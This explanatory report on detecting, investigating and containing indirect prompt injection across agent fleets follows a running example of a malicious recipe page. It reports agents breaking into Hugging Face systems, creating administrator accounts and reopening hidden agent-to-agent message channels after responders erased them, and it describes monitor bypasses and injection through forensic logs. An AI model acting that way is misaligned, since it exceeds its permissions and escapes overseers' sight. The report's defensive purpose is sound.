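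A deployer learns little from a detector's score on one benchmark. PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and close to last on AgentDojo. Liu found over 1,000 BIPIA inputs in its published training data, but none of the attacks he tested it on. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on planted instructions in documents and tool outputs, ranked first on both agent tests, and Liu found no overlap between the training data he checked and any of the three tests. False-positive rates were more consistent between the two agent tests, and a deployer can easily measure them on its own agents' harmless traffic.

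A 1% false-positive rate per output also adds up over a task. The AgentDojo tasks had about 3.5 tool outputs each, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of outputs at random would flag about 3.5% of tasks, or 35,000 in a million runs. If flags were counted by source, though, the mustard page would be obvious. A detector as good as the best ones here would flag more than 200 of the 300 compromised agents, compared with about six false flags on a harmless page with the same readership. Liu treats his detection rates as upper bounds because all the attacks came from public benchmarks.

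Anthropic reports that in March 2026 its action classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data away. Apollo Research, a safety company, later tested the classifier with artificial attacks, and Anthropic's improvements reduced the share it missed from 12% to 7%.

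Anthropic also reported that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its latest models with auto mode, the feature that includes this classifier. This is weak evidence about the monitoring, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it, so 720 attempts would produce less than one success anyway. Less than three weeks later, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that security researcher Johann Rehberger had an attack that he said worked 80% of the time.

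### What the companies disclose

All four large companies discussed here describe some monitoring for injection. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that it scans all untrusted content that enters its browser agent's context. Microsoft (2025) connects its injection detector, Prompt Shields, to Defender so that customers can see alerts across their whole organisation. For agents built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft also stops suspicious actions as they happen and alerts the customer's security team.

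OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes several AI monitors that the company can update quickly when it discovers a new attack. The monitors can also catch people who use OpenAI's own platform to develop and test attacks, before those attacks reach the web. A deployer could never see this activity. The current version adds that the systems scan continuously and block attempts in real time.

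Google emphasises finding attacks before criminals use them. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a catalogue of attacks found by Google's testers and outside researchers, and in public reports. Staff reproduce each attack and assign it to a team. They then simulate attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs, with and without a given defence, to measure how much the defence helps.

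These statements show that monitoring exists, but they don't include false-alarm rates across live customer traffic or indicate whether anyone counts alerts about one web page across all customers. VentureBeat compared what the companies published for three models from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic gave attack success rates with safeguards on and off, while OpenAI and Google did not. Without such figures, outsiders can't estimate how long the mustard page would go unnoticed.

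### Test agents

A platform can investigate a suspicious page by sending a test agent to read it first. The test agent runs the same model as the real ones but has a fake account, fake money and fake passwords. If it reads a recipe page and tries to buy mustard, the platform learns that the page can manipulate agents, and no real money is spent. Anthropic similarly advises developers to try unfamiliar outside tools on fake data first.

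Testing every page on the web would be impractical, but testing only the few that collect several flags takes little compute. Even the large company with 400 false alarms could send five test agents to each page in 2,000 runs. Testing also helps identify harmless pages that detectors always flag, such as security articles, since most of these would presumably do nothing to the test agents.

The mustard page compromises half the agents that read it, so there is about a 97% chance that at least one of five test agents would follow it. A page that compromises 5% of its readers would have a 77% chance of compromising none of the five, but would still compromise 500 of the 10,000 agents in the running example. The platform would need 59 test runs for a 95% chance of catching this second page. The test agents also need realistic tasks, because the other material an agent has read can affect how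 it judges a page.

Fake data can also reveal an attack that nobody was testing for. During an internal exercise at Anthropic, staff shared a working malicious prompt on Slack. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the team added a canary string, distinctive text that would show up if an agent picked up the prompt. Responders investigating the mustard page could expose their own agents in the same way by pasting its text into a shared report.

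### Reports from users and researchers

Outside researchers sometimes find what a company's monitoring has missed. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, they reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project. Another report showed that a malicious file could lead Claude Cowork to send a user's files to an attacker. Google and OpenAI pay for reports of injection attacks, though OpenAI requires that the attack could realistically expose users' data.

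Such reports usually describe an attack that could happen, but users can report one that already has. A single complaint about mustard, though, looks like an ordinary refund request. If 200 people paid for the jar and one in 100 complained, the supermarket would receive two complaints, perhaps at different branches, while its sales figures would show all 200 jars. Support staff can make complaints more useful by asking whether an agent placed the order and, if so, what it had been reading.

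Someone also has to read the reports, which Cline failed to do with Adnan Khan's warnings.

### Delays, privacy and deleted records

Counting by source works best when an agent misbehaves soon after reading the page, but some attacks take longer. Anthropic warns that instructions saved in an agent's memory load again every time it starts, and Dehghantanha lists delayed triggers among the effects of tampering with a searchable document collection. Suppose the soup agent saves the mustard line in its notes and acts on it a week later, while reading a bicycle shop's page. An analyst who looks only at the latest page will blame the bicycle shop instead of the page the line came from.

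The analyst could instead list everything the agent had read that week. At 20 documents a day, each alert would have 140 possible sources. The mustard recipe would appear on the lists of all 15 flagged agents, but so might a popular weather site. The analyst would then have to check how many unflagged agents had read each page, because almost everyone's agent reads the weather site and very few read the recipe.

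This works only if the records still exist. A platform that deletes its agents' reading history after three days can't make the week-long comparison. Microsoft notes that minimal logging, short retention and anonymised inputs protect users' privacy but leave investigators with less information, and urges companies to settle the conflict before an incident.

Consent rules can shrink the sample too. When Anthropic studied harmful actions in real coding sessions, it used only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. If a platform applied the same rule to its alerts and one account in five had agreed, the 15 flags on the mustard page would fall to three, below a threshold of five. A platform could avoid much of this loss by keeping only the address of each public page and the daily number of reads and flags, without storing anyone's conversations. It would notice the mustard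 page within minutes, but it couldn't tell from those totals whose agents had bought the jars.

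## Which agents were affected, and what did they do?

Once a platform has confirmed that the mustard page is malicious, responders have to find out whose agents read it, which of those agents followed its instructions, and where the effects spread. Suppose they start half an hour after the malicious line appeared. By then, although the responders don't know these numbers yet, the page has exposed 600 agents and compromised 300 of them, and 40 of the 300 have permission to send data outside their owners' accounts.

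### Finding every agent that read the page

To choose a start time for the search, responders have to establish when the malicious line appeared, since the recipe may have been harmless for years. The site owner may have an edit history, but the owner could also be the attacker, so a copy saved by a search provider or web archive is better evidence. If a provider's 9:00 copy is clean and its 9:20 copy contains the line, the search should start at 9:00. Starting at 9:20 could miss agents that read the malicious line, while starting early only adds some agents that read a harmless page. The search may also have to cover the time after the line was deleted, because a search service may have kept returning a stored copy.

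Searching by address alone gives the wrong list of agents, since the text at an address can change and the same text can appear at several addresses. Responders can deal with both problems by using a content hash, a short code calculated from a text that changes if even one letter of the text does. Suppose 900 agents opened the address during the window. The hashes show that 320 received the clean page and 580 the malicious one. A search for the malicious hash at other addresses finds 20 more agents that read a copy on a recipe-sharing site, so 600 agents received the malicious text in total.

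Many pages also contain a date, an advert or a comment count, so almost every visitor gets slightly different text and a different hash. A platform can get around this by hashing each paragraph separately, because the malicious paragraph then has the same hash wherever it appears word for word. This still misses agents that received the instructions in a summary or a reworded note.

### What the logs need to contain

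CoSAI recommends a set of log fields for AI systems. These are the most useful ones for finding victims:

| Field | What it answers | In the mustard case |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | When did each event happen? | Did the agent read the page after the line appeared? |
| Identity | Which user or machine account acted? | Whose basket needs checking? |
| Prompt text | What did the model receive? | Did the user ask for mustard? |
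| Completion text | What did the model produce? | What did the agent tell the user? |
| Model name and version | Which model handled the run? | Are agents on other models likely to be affected? |
| Retrieved documents | What did the agent fetch? | Did it receive the recipe page? |
| Tool calls | What did the agent do through its tools? | Did it buy the jar or send anything? |
| Trace or session identifier | Which records belong to the same run? | Did this purchase follow that page? |

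CoSAI's other fields, such as response time and the number of tokens used, are more helpful for noticing an attack. The list has no field for a hash of each document or for what an agent wrote to its memory, though CoSAI doesn't present it as complete. If a platform logged only the listed fields, its logs might show that an agent opened the recipe page but not which version it saw.

### When nobody logged what agents read

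Without a record of which documents each agent retrieved, responders can't separate the 600 exposed agents from the rest of the fleet and have to treat all 10,000 as exposed. If checking one agent takes ten minutes, checking them all takes almost 1,700 hours instead of 100. If the whole fleet has the same mix of permissions as the 300 compromised agents, about 1,300 owners would have to consider whether their private data had leaked, although only 40 had a compromised agent that could have sent it.

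Responders could search all 10,000 agents' tool calls for mustard purchases instead. But they may know only one of the page's effects, and this search would miss agents that might have sent an email rather than bought mustard. CoSAI suggests also using logs from outside systems, such as web servers and databases. The recipe site's own log would show who requested the page, but if a page-fetching provider downloaded it for the agents, the log may contain only the provider's address.

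Incomplete logs are also a problem when an investigation starts from a bad result. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent, produced a report containing false information. From the log, an analyst could rule out the web pages and suspect a file in the agent's document collection. But the log didn't record individual function calls, which left 1,518 places in the program's code where the false text could have entered, and checking them by hand would take hours.

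Cai and colleagues built a tool that groups these places by the kind of source they read from, and an analyst using it found the right one in all eight test incidents. They tested it only on programs with a fixed sequence of steps, not on agents like OpenClaw, where the model decides what to do next. The tool's groupings can also show developers where to add a log entry. Cai and colleagues explain that developers often can't predict which calls an investigator will need, and that some turn off detailed logging because of cost or privacy.

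### Separating exposed agents from compromised ones

Responders look for the 300 compromised agents among the 600 by comparing each agent's actions with its user's request. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes an injection defence that sorts tool calls into those supported by the user's request and those driven by something the agent read. In normal work, an agent acts mainly because of the request, and the documents mostly supply details.

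Legitimate tool use can be hard to tell apart from an attack. If a man asks his agent to buy the ingredients for the best soup, and it buys cumin because a recipe page lists it, the page influenced the purchase, but the man authorised it. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) warns that tests of what caused an action can therefore mistake legitimate tool use for an attack. Responders should check whether the user's request covered the action, as well as whether the page prompted it.

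The 320 agents that read the clean page are a useful comparison group. If three of them bought mustard, then about 1% of these agents buy it for ordinary reasons, and responders should expect a few such purchases among the 600 too. If 100 of the 320 had bought it, buying mustard would be a poor sign of compromise.

Some runs will stay unclear. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied fixed rules to 694 runs by agents in a simulated bank, many of them under attack. They classed 23 runs as incidents and 394 as harmless, but could not resolve the other 277 (40%). A responder who needs a yes or no for each agent will have to guess at the unclear ones. It is safer to list them separately and treat them as compromised until someone has asked their owners.

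### Following the effects

For each compromised agent, responders list the data it read, the messages it sent, the credentials it used and the memories it wrote. They start with the 40 agents that could send data outside the organization, because nobody can take back a leaked document. Those agents' tool calls might show that 25 sent nothing, 12 contacted an address they had never used before, and three have incomplete logs. Responders should assume that those three leaked data. They should also treat any password an agent read as exposed, even if the agent never used it.

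The other 260 agents can still cause harm. If one of them writes the mustard line into a shared file, an agent with wider permissions may read it. Responders therefore have to search for agents that read each copy of the instructions, as they did for the original page, and repeat this until they find no new agents. The man's sister would appear on the list at this stage, since her agent read his notes but never opened the recipe.

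Some effects appear after the agent has stopped. Investigators often trace an attack by checking which programs started which others. *AgentLoupe* (2026) points out that this trail breaks when an agent leaves behind a file or scheduled job that an unrelated program runs later. That program's activity then looks like an isolated event. Responders should look for anything a compromised agent created or changed, even if nothing has used it yet.

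### Microsoft's playbook

Microsoft (2026) published an investigation playbook in June for the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant and Azure AI services. Investigators first establish who used the system, when, and which service was involved. They then look at the context, such as what the system accessed and whether that was expected. They consider signals such as injection alerts only alongside this information, which should make them less likely to mistake an alert for proof.

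According to the news site TechInformed, the playbook tells investigators to work out how far the incident reached using the files, emails and calendar items that Copilot referred to in an interaction. A positive result from Microsoft's jailbreak detector counts only as a potential sign of an attack. For Azure, the playbook includes a search for credential-theft alerts that occur within an hour of someone listing access keys or changing a deployment. Exposed credentials need attention even if the search finds no such activity. The playbook also covers agents that people can use without logging in, because investigators may struggle to link what these agents did to a named person.

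This approach works well for an attack through a shared company file. Microsoft records which files, sites and other resources Copilot accessed for each user, so an administrator who finds a malicious file could search for everyone whose Copilot had read it. But these audit records don't include the full text of prompts and responses, so investigators have to look that up in separate tools to find out which of those users Copilot misled.

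Companies should also test whether their logs contain the events that the documentation lists. Researchers at Datadog, a monitoring company, found that Microsoft 365 did not record some administrative changes to Copilot Studio agents, even though Microsoft had listed those changes as logged.

### A common format for agent logs

Platforms name and arrange their records differently, so a search across five platforms may need five versions of the same query. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for system records, is trying to fix this with its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which define standard records for agents. A span is the record of one operation, such as a call to a model.

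OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. Version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, a widely used protocol for connecting agents to tools. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.40 added a span for retrieval, the operation that matters most for finding exposed agents. In June 2026 the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported that they still had "Development" status and that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. Two platforms that both use OpenTelemetry may therefore record the same page visit differently. Responders need to know which version each platform follows before they conclude from an empty search that no agent read the page.

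### Why a replay can't fill the gaps

If a log is incomplete, responders may want to show the agent the malicious document again and watch what it does. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains why this may not reproduce the original run. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many requests a server is processing together. A model run by a lab can therefore give different answers to the same input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from its choice of words.

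Repeated replays can still help responders estimate how many agents were compromised. If an agent buys mustard in 50 of 100 replays, responders should expect about 300 of the 600 exposed agents to be compromised, but they can't tell from the replays which ones.

Shah's method reruns an agent many times from each step and measures how often the bad result still occurs, to find the last step at which a different choice could have prevented it. For the soup agent, that step would probably be the decision to buy mustard, not the payment that followed. Shah tested the method with simulated tools on artificial cases with known answers, but with real tools each replay could place another order.

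Since nobody can regenerate the original run, responders need to save the evidence before they change anything. CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment, including the model's weights and any database the system searches. A deployer that uses a lab's hosted model can't copy the weights, so the raw outputs and exact model version become more important. CoSAI also lists resetting an agent's memory as a way to contain an attack, but if responders do that before making a copy, they may delete a note that would have explained the agent's later actions.

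Responders should also save the page as the agents received it, because the site owner may have removed the malicious line by the time an investigator visits.

### Finding the passage responsible

The malicious line might be in one of 300 comments under the recipe. Responders need to find it so they can identify who posted it and search for copies elsewhere. Two published methods automate finding the line.

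*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits a document into short segments and uses a detector to find the ones that contain injected instructions. It then checks nearby segments for text that doesn't fit the rest of the document. It doesn't need access to the agent's model, but someone must already know that the document is contaminated.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) traces a harmful output back to the passages that contributed most to it. It uses attention weights, numbers inside a model that indicate how strongly the model draws on each earlier piece of text. For closed models such as GPT-5, where outsiders can't see these numbers, the researchers gave the same text and output to a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and used its attention weights instead.

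In the table, precision is the share of flagged text that was malicious, and recall is the share of malicious text that the method flagged.

| Method and test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PromptLocate, general injection benchmark | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
| PromptLocate, four kinds of agent task | 0.86–0.98 | 0.73–0.96 |
| AttnTrace, planted false information | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| TracLLM, an earlier method, same test | 0.80 | 0.80 |
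| AttnTrace, injections that misled GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Small model asked to cite its own sources, injection tests | 0.21–0.25 | 0.16–0.22 |

The precision was 0.68 partly because AttnTrace always returned five passages in the test, and usually fewer than five were malicious. These false positives matter little in practice. A person can read five passages in a minute, and responders need to do this only once because all 600 agents read the same page. A missed passage is a bigger problem, since the site owner might delete one malicious comment and leave another.

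Wang and colleagues argue that PromptLocate can't find false information that contains no instruction. An example would be a comment claiming that lentil soup is unsafe to eat without mustard.

### Using a model to read the logs

Responders with 600 logs to check will probably want a language model's help. Yun and colleagues tested how far investigators can trust one by giving GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 records of 64 actions from the simulated bank and asking which sources the agents had cited. The agents used short labels such as "in-3" for their sources. In 28 cases, nobody could tell which source a label referred to without a table the researchers had withheld, so the right answer was that the evidence was insufficient.

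Without the table that links labels to records, Sonnet still named a source in 26 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. Sonnet guessed correctly 22 times, so a spot check of its answers could easily miss the problem. When the researchers supplied the table, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels either answered correctly or correctly declined to answer in all 64 cases. Investigators should use ordinary software wherever exact matching is enough, and platforms should keep these tables.

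Models have also done badly at identifying the step that caused a failure. Shah reports that the best accuracy on a 2025 benchmark was about 14%. Current models may do better.

Each of the 600 logs may also contain the malicious line, so a model that analyses them all could read it 600 times. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) showed that text planted in evidence could change the conclusions of an AI-assisted investigation. CoSAI suggests running AI analysis tools in an isolated environment. The tools also shouldn't have access to accounts or the internet, and investigators should check the tools' findings against the original records before acting on them.

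### Full logs and privacy

The most useful log for an investigator would contain everything people told their agents and everything the agents read, including private emails, so it would also be valuable to a thief. CoSAI recommends privacy controls for logged prompts and advises organisations to decide at the design stage how long to keep data. Cost also limits what companies record. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* notes that monitoring prompts and responses can be expensive.

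A platform can reduce the conflict by storing full conversations separately, under stricter access rules, from basic records that contain only times, document hashes, tool calls and trace identifiers for all 10,000 agents. After the mustard attack, investigators could use the basic records to find the 600 exposed agents and open only their conversations. Without a record of what each agent read, they might have to search 10,000 people's conversations, so collecting less data in advance can mean a greater loss of privacy after an attack.

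The basic records are still sensitive. A list of pages that someone's agent visited might reveal an illness or a debt. Hashing doesn't fully hide the pages, because anyone can hash a public page and look for a match.

The platform might delete conversations after a week and keep basic records for three months. If someone discovered the mustard page on the tenth day, responders could still find the 600 agents and see which ones had bought mustard. Because the conversations would be gone, responders would have to ask the owners whether they had wanted the mustard.

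## How can the damage be stopped?

If 300 agents are following a malicious line half an hour after it appeared on a web page, and ten more are being compromised every minute, responders need to take at least two actions. They have to delete the line to protect agents that haven't read it yet, and separately stop the 300 that are already following it. Different companies often have to carry out these actions, and responders have to choose them before they know how many agents are involved.

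### Where responders can act

The table lists actions from narrowest to broadest. A gateway is software that an agent's incoming and outgoing traffic passes through. The times are rough estimates, except for the one-day filter update, which OpenAI has reported.

| Action | Who controls it | Speed | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the line | Site owner or web host | Minutes, once someone reaches them | Almost none | Copies elsewhere; the owner may be the attacker |
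| Stop returning the page | Search, cache and page-fetching providers | Minutes to hours | Users lose a page, or a whole site | Local caches; agents that fetch pages directly |
| Filter the text at a gateway | Deployer or platform | Minutes for exact wording | Some harmless text disappears | Reworded copies; traffic that avoids the gateway |
| Require approval for risky tools | Deployer or platform | Minutes, if the control exists | Unattended tasks stall | People approve without reading |
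| Cut outside connections | Deployer or platform | Minutes | Most web tasks stop | Damage inside the user's own accounts |
| Revoke credentials | Deployer, or the service that issued them | Minutes to hours | Legitimate tasks fail too | Data already taken; overlooked keys |
| Pause affected agents | Deployer or platform | Minutes for hosted agents | Tasks stop halfway | Agents missing from the list |
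| Update filters, or suspend a feature for everyone | Lab | About a day for one filter; longer for a model | A suspension affects every user | Self-hosted open-weight models; agents that already obeyed |

Narrow actions against the document are less reliable than they look because agents may still read copied or cached versions. However, a gateway that recognises the malicious paragraph can remove it from any copy with the same wording.

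User approval works best when ordinary software enforces it. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that the company's browsing agent asked its user to confirm 92% of the actions that needed confirmation. The model controlled when to ask, so a malicious page might also stop the model from asking. Software that holds every payment until the user responds doesn't have this weakness, but the user must still notice a bad request, and most testers in Anthropic's coding study did not.

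A lab can't update a copy of an open-weight model that someone else is running. If an agent runs on such a copy and doesn't use a hosting platform, only its owner can pause it. A search provider can still protect the agent by delisting the page, if the agent finds its recipes through that provider.

### Contain first, but keep the evidence

Microsoft puts stopping the harm ahead of understanding it and divides the work into three stages. In the first hour, responders block known malicious inputs, apply filters and restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for wider patterns and extend these protections, using automation because there may be thousands of related items. The third stage, permanent changes to classifiers and models, takes longer, but the earlier measures allow time for it. Microsoft considers block lists useful in an emergency but expects them to fail as a permanent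 solution because attackers adapt.

Most containment doesn't destroy evidence, so it can start before responders make the forensic copies that CoSAI advises making first. If all containment waited an hour for copying, the mustard page would compromise another 600 agents. Responders can block a page or revoke a password at once, because the agent's records stay intact. They can also save the page itself in seconds. Only steps such as resetting an agent's memory or deleting its virtual machine have to wait for a copy.

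Even then, responders can stop the agent. In CoSAI's sample playbook for attacks on memory, they suspend access to the suspect memory, send analysts a snapshot, and delete the malicious entry after the analysis.

Preserved evidence helped OpenAI in July 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents used. They contacted Hugging Face the same day, and the two companies realised they might be investigating the same incident. If the responders had deleted the files, they might have taken longer to connect the two investigations.

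### CoSAI's advice for different systems

CoSAI recommends different containment measures depending on how a system is built.

| Type of system | CoSAI's advice | In the mustard case |
|---|---|---|
| Basic language model | Validate inputs, filter content, reduce the temperature | Block the malicious text |
| Model with memory | Reset memory, isolate sessions, purge conversation history | Stop the agent from loading a saved mustard line |
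| Model that searches a document collection | Quarantine the source, validate search results | Remove the recipe from the collection |
| Agent | Disable tools, strengthen authorisation, check for excessive permissions | Turn off purchases |
| Agent that searches a document collection | Combine these measures and secure the interfaces | Remove the recipe and turn off purchases |

The soup agent belongs in several rows, because it reads documents, keeps notes and buys things. Turning off purchases would prevent more orders but leave the mustard line in its notes.

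Lowering the temperature is probably the least useful suggestion. It makes a model choose its most likely response more often, which makes matters worse if that response is to follow the malicious document's instructions.

CoSAI also has a sample playbook for prompt injection, in which the response depends on where the malicious text came from. If a user typed the text, responders suspend the session and ask a person to review it. If the text is in the agent's configuration, they take the agent offline. If it came from a web page, they filter the page, rank it lower or remove it. The web page branch has no step for suspending agents that have already read the page, so following it exactly would protect agents that hadn't yet read it but leave the 300 compromised agents buying mustard.

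### What labs have done centrally

OpenAI has published one of the few response times for prompt injection. Its Operator agent, released in January 2025, had a separate monitor that watched the agent's screen and paused the agent if it detected a possible attack. After testers discovered new attacks, OpenAI raised the share of attacks the monitor caught from 79% to 99% in one day. Even at that speed, the fix would have come after every agent in the running example had read the mustard page, which would take a little over eight hours.

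Automatic pauses also interrupt harmless tasks. The monitor wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. If these errors were independent, an agent that viewed 50 screens during a task would have about a 15% chance of at least one needless pause.

Google can make some changes without retraining a model. Gavish describes central software that applies fixed rules across Google Workspace, such as when a user must confirm an action and which tools an agent may use in sequence. Staff can respond to a new attack by changing a setting or blocking a pattern of text. Gavish calls these "point fixes" and says they are faster than updating a model, but doesn't say how long they take.

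Retraining may protect against a wider range of wording. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it had trained a new model for its Atlas browser agent and released it to all users, after automated testing found a new class of injection attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) suggests using the same process against attacks already under way, by imitating them and training on the results. It doesn't give the time from discovery to release.

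OpenAI also offers Lockdown Mode, a setting that cuts many of ChatGPT's outside connections. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported on it in February, when OpenAI planned to extend it to consumer plans. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, which covered that extension, reports that the setting disables live browsing, agent mode, deep research and file downloads. It therefore doesn't suit someone who wants an agent to do their shopping.

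OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that Lockdown Mode limits browsing to cached pages so that an attacker can't use a live request to steal data. A cached recipe may still contain the mustard line, which could affect ChatGPT's answer. Lockdown Mode is optional, and OpenAI didn't design it to be switched on for everyone in an emergency.

There seems to be no public account of a lab suspending an agent feature for all its customers because of a live injection attack. The best-documented shutdown of many agents is OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident, but a malicious document did not cause that incident.

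| Date in July 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 | Received an alert about unusual activity and began stopping the evaluations involved |
| 20 | Disabled 311 repositories that agents used to exchange messages; removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created |
| 23 | Had reports that all work using the family of models was shut down |
| 25 | Stopped all training and use of the main model involved |
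| 29 | Found another version from the same family and shut it down |

OpenAI owned the models and controlled the environment they ran in, but took ten days to find the last version. A platform trying to stop agents that belong to 600 households should expect to miss some.

### The order for one shared page

When many agents read the same malicious page, these steps make sense:

1. Save the page as the agents received it.
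2. Block its address and the malicious paragraph on the platform, and ask search and page-fetching providers to do the same.
3. Hold payments and outgoing messages from all 600 exposed agents, starting with the 80 or so that can send data outside their owners' accounts.
4. Revoke any credentials that those agents may have revealed.
5. Ask the site owner or web host to delete the line.

Blocking the page comes before stopping agents because the page is the source of every new compromise. Holding actions from all 600 agents is quicker than first working out which 300 are compromised. Someone should report the attack to the lab during the second step, because a filter update may take a day.

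The site owner should be notified last, because the owner may be the attacker and could change the page after learning about the investigation. If the malicious line is in a comment on a site that millions of agents use, the platform should remove only that comment from what agents receive.

Responders should keep watching after the block. If agents that never opened the page start buying mustard, either another copy is in circulation or agents are passing the instructions to each other.

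### The order for spread between agents

With agent-to-agent spread, each compromised agent is a new source, so the first job is to close the routes between agents:

1. Stop agents from writing to shared files, shared memories and message channels, even if they look healthy.
2. Suspend the agents known to be compromised, without clearing their memories, beginning with those in contact with the most others.
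3. Hold payments and outgoing messages from the remaining agents that may have received the instructions, and revoke exposed credentials.
4. Find the original page and all stored copies before reopening any channel.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains why the routes are a good target. In the AgentWorm experiments, spread depended on agents being able to contact each other and change their own lasting configuration. An attack through memory works only if an agent accepts a malicious note, retrieves it later and has enough authority to do damage. Responders can stop an attack by removing any one of the conditions it depends on. They can block writes to a shared file, for example, without knowing which agents are compromised or how the instructions are worded.

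Holding payments and outgoing messages is the third step because limiting what agents can do may not stop the spread, as Zhang and colleagues found when they restricted commands. But if agents are already sending out private data, responders should do it at the same time as the first step.

A channel between agents can reopen after its messages are erased. In early July 2026, OpenAI's agents were leaving messages for each other in an internal service meant for software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how security staff rebuilt the service after an outage, which erased the messages. The leaders of that response didn't know the message board existed. By 8 July, agents had found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt service. On 20 July, responders blocked access to the service from the research environment, and they later removed it from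 that environment.

Those agents were looking for ways to communicate. Agents only following a line about mustard probably wouldn't invent a new channel, so closing the known ones should work better. But OpenAI also found that agents didn't consistently distrust goals from other agents, which is a good reason to include healthy-looking agents in the first step.

### Containment inside the agent

People may respond too slowly to either kind of attack, so some researchers want agents to handle part of the response themselves. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which developers write rules in ordinary language. Each rule names a tool, describes what counts as an incident after the agent uses it, and lists the corrective steps. In one example, the agent deletes a sensitive file that it has copied into an unprotected folder. After dealing with an incident, the agent abandons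 its original task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

The researchers tested AIR on coding agents, agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, and agents that operate a computer. It detected more than 90% of incidents, and repaired the damage and prevented a repeat in more than 95% of cases. Such a system could contain an incident within a single task, long before a human responder started investigating.

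AIR has two weaknesses against the mustard page. It checks for an incident after each action, so the agent may already have placed the order or sent the email. It also relies on the agent to judge whether something has gone wrong and fix it, and an agent that has accepted the page's instructions may see nothing wrong with buying mustard. A deployer could reduce the second weakness by using separate software that never reads the page to do the check.

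### Should a platform pause its whole fleet?

The hardest decision comes when a platform has a worrying pattern but no proof. Suppose it needs an hour to find out whether the mustard page is malicious, and can either pause its 10,000 agents or let them run during that hour.

If the attack is real, waiting an hour would let the malicious page compromise another 600 agents, about 80 of which can send data externally. If each of those 80 leaks data once, at an average cost of $4,000 per leak, the delay would cost about $320,000.

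Pausing also does harm. Suppose the delay costs $0.50 for each of 10,000 agents, or $5,000 in total. Suppose also that one agent in 100 is at a point where stopping does $200 of damage, perhaps because it has cancelled a hotel booking and not yet made the new one. That adds $20,000, so the pause costs $25,000 whether or not there is an attack.

If q is the probability that the attack is real, pausing is worthwhile when:

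q > cost of pausing ÷ loss that pausing would prevent

The threshold here is $25,000 ÷ $320,000, or about 8%. The threshold changes a lot if the platform blocks the page first or pauses only the agents that can send data.

| Agents paused | Cost of pausing | Threshold with no block | Threshold if a block already stops 90% of compromises |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | $25,000 | 8% | 78% |
| The 1,300 or so that can send data outside | About $3,300 | 1% | 10% |

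Once the page is blocked, pausing every agent makes sense only if the platform is already fairly sure that the attack is real, but pausing the 1,300 agents is reasonable on much weaker evidence. If the only possible harm were a $5 jar, waiting an hour would cost at most $3,000, and pausing every agent would be a mistake even if the attack were certain.

All these costs are invented, and a real platform would know its own only roughly. The calculation also ignores agents that are already compromised, which a pause would stop too, so it understates the case for pausing. If the compromise spreads from agent to agent, the case is stronger, because each compromise prevented early also prevents later ones.

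A platform can decide in stages. It could pause the 1,300 agents, send test agents to the page, and decide about the other 8,700 when the results come back a few minutes later.

OpenAI's experience shows the danger of waiting. CyberScoop reported that a monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on 27 June 2026, but the run continued. OpenAI took the affected service offline only after it failed on 4 July, and resumed evaluations on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company admitted, with hindsight, that early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

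The right choice is clearer in hindsight, so judging whether OpenAI should have stopped the run on 27 June also requires knowing how many similar flags had turned out to be harmless. Microsoft argues that escalating unnecessarily does little harm, while escalating late can do a lot. That is true of waking a manager at night, but halting 10,000 agents is much more disruptive. Pausing everything after a few flags would also give pranksters an easy way to shut down the platform.

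When a platform pauses its agents, it is usually safer to let each agent finish its current step and start no new ones, unless that step is the harmful one. Stopping an agent partway through a step could leave a file half written or make it unclear whether a payment went through. Xiao and colleagues point out that the side effects of an agent's actions can build up across steps and tools, which complicates containment. Deployers could also mark tasks that need a person to take over if the agent stops.

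### Who decides

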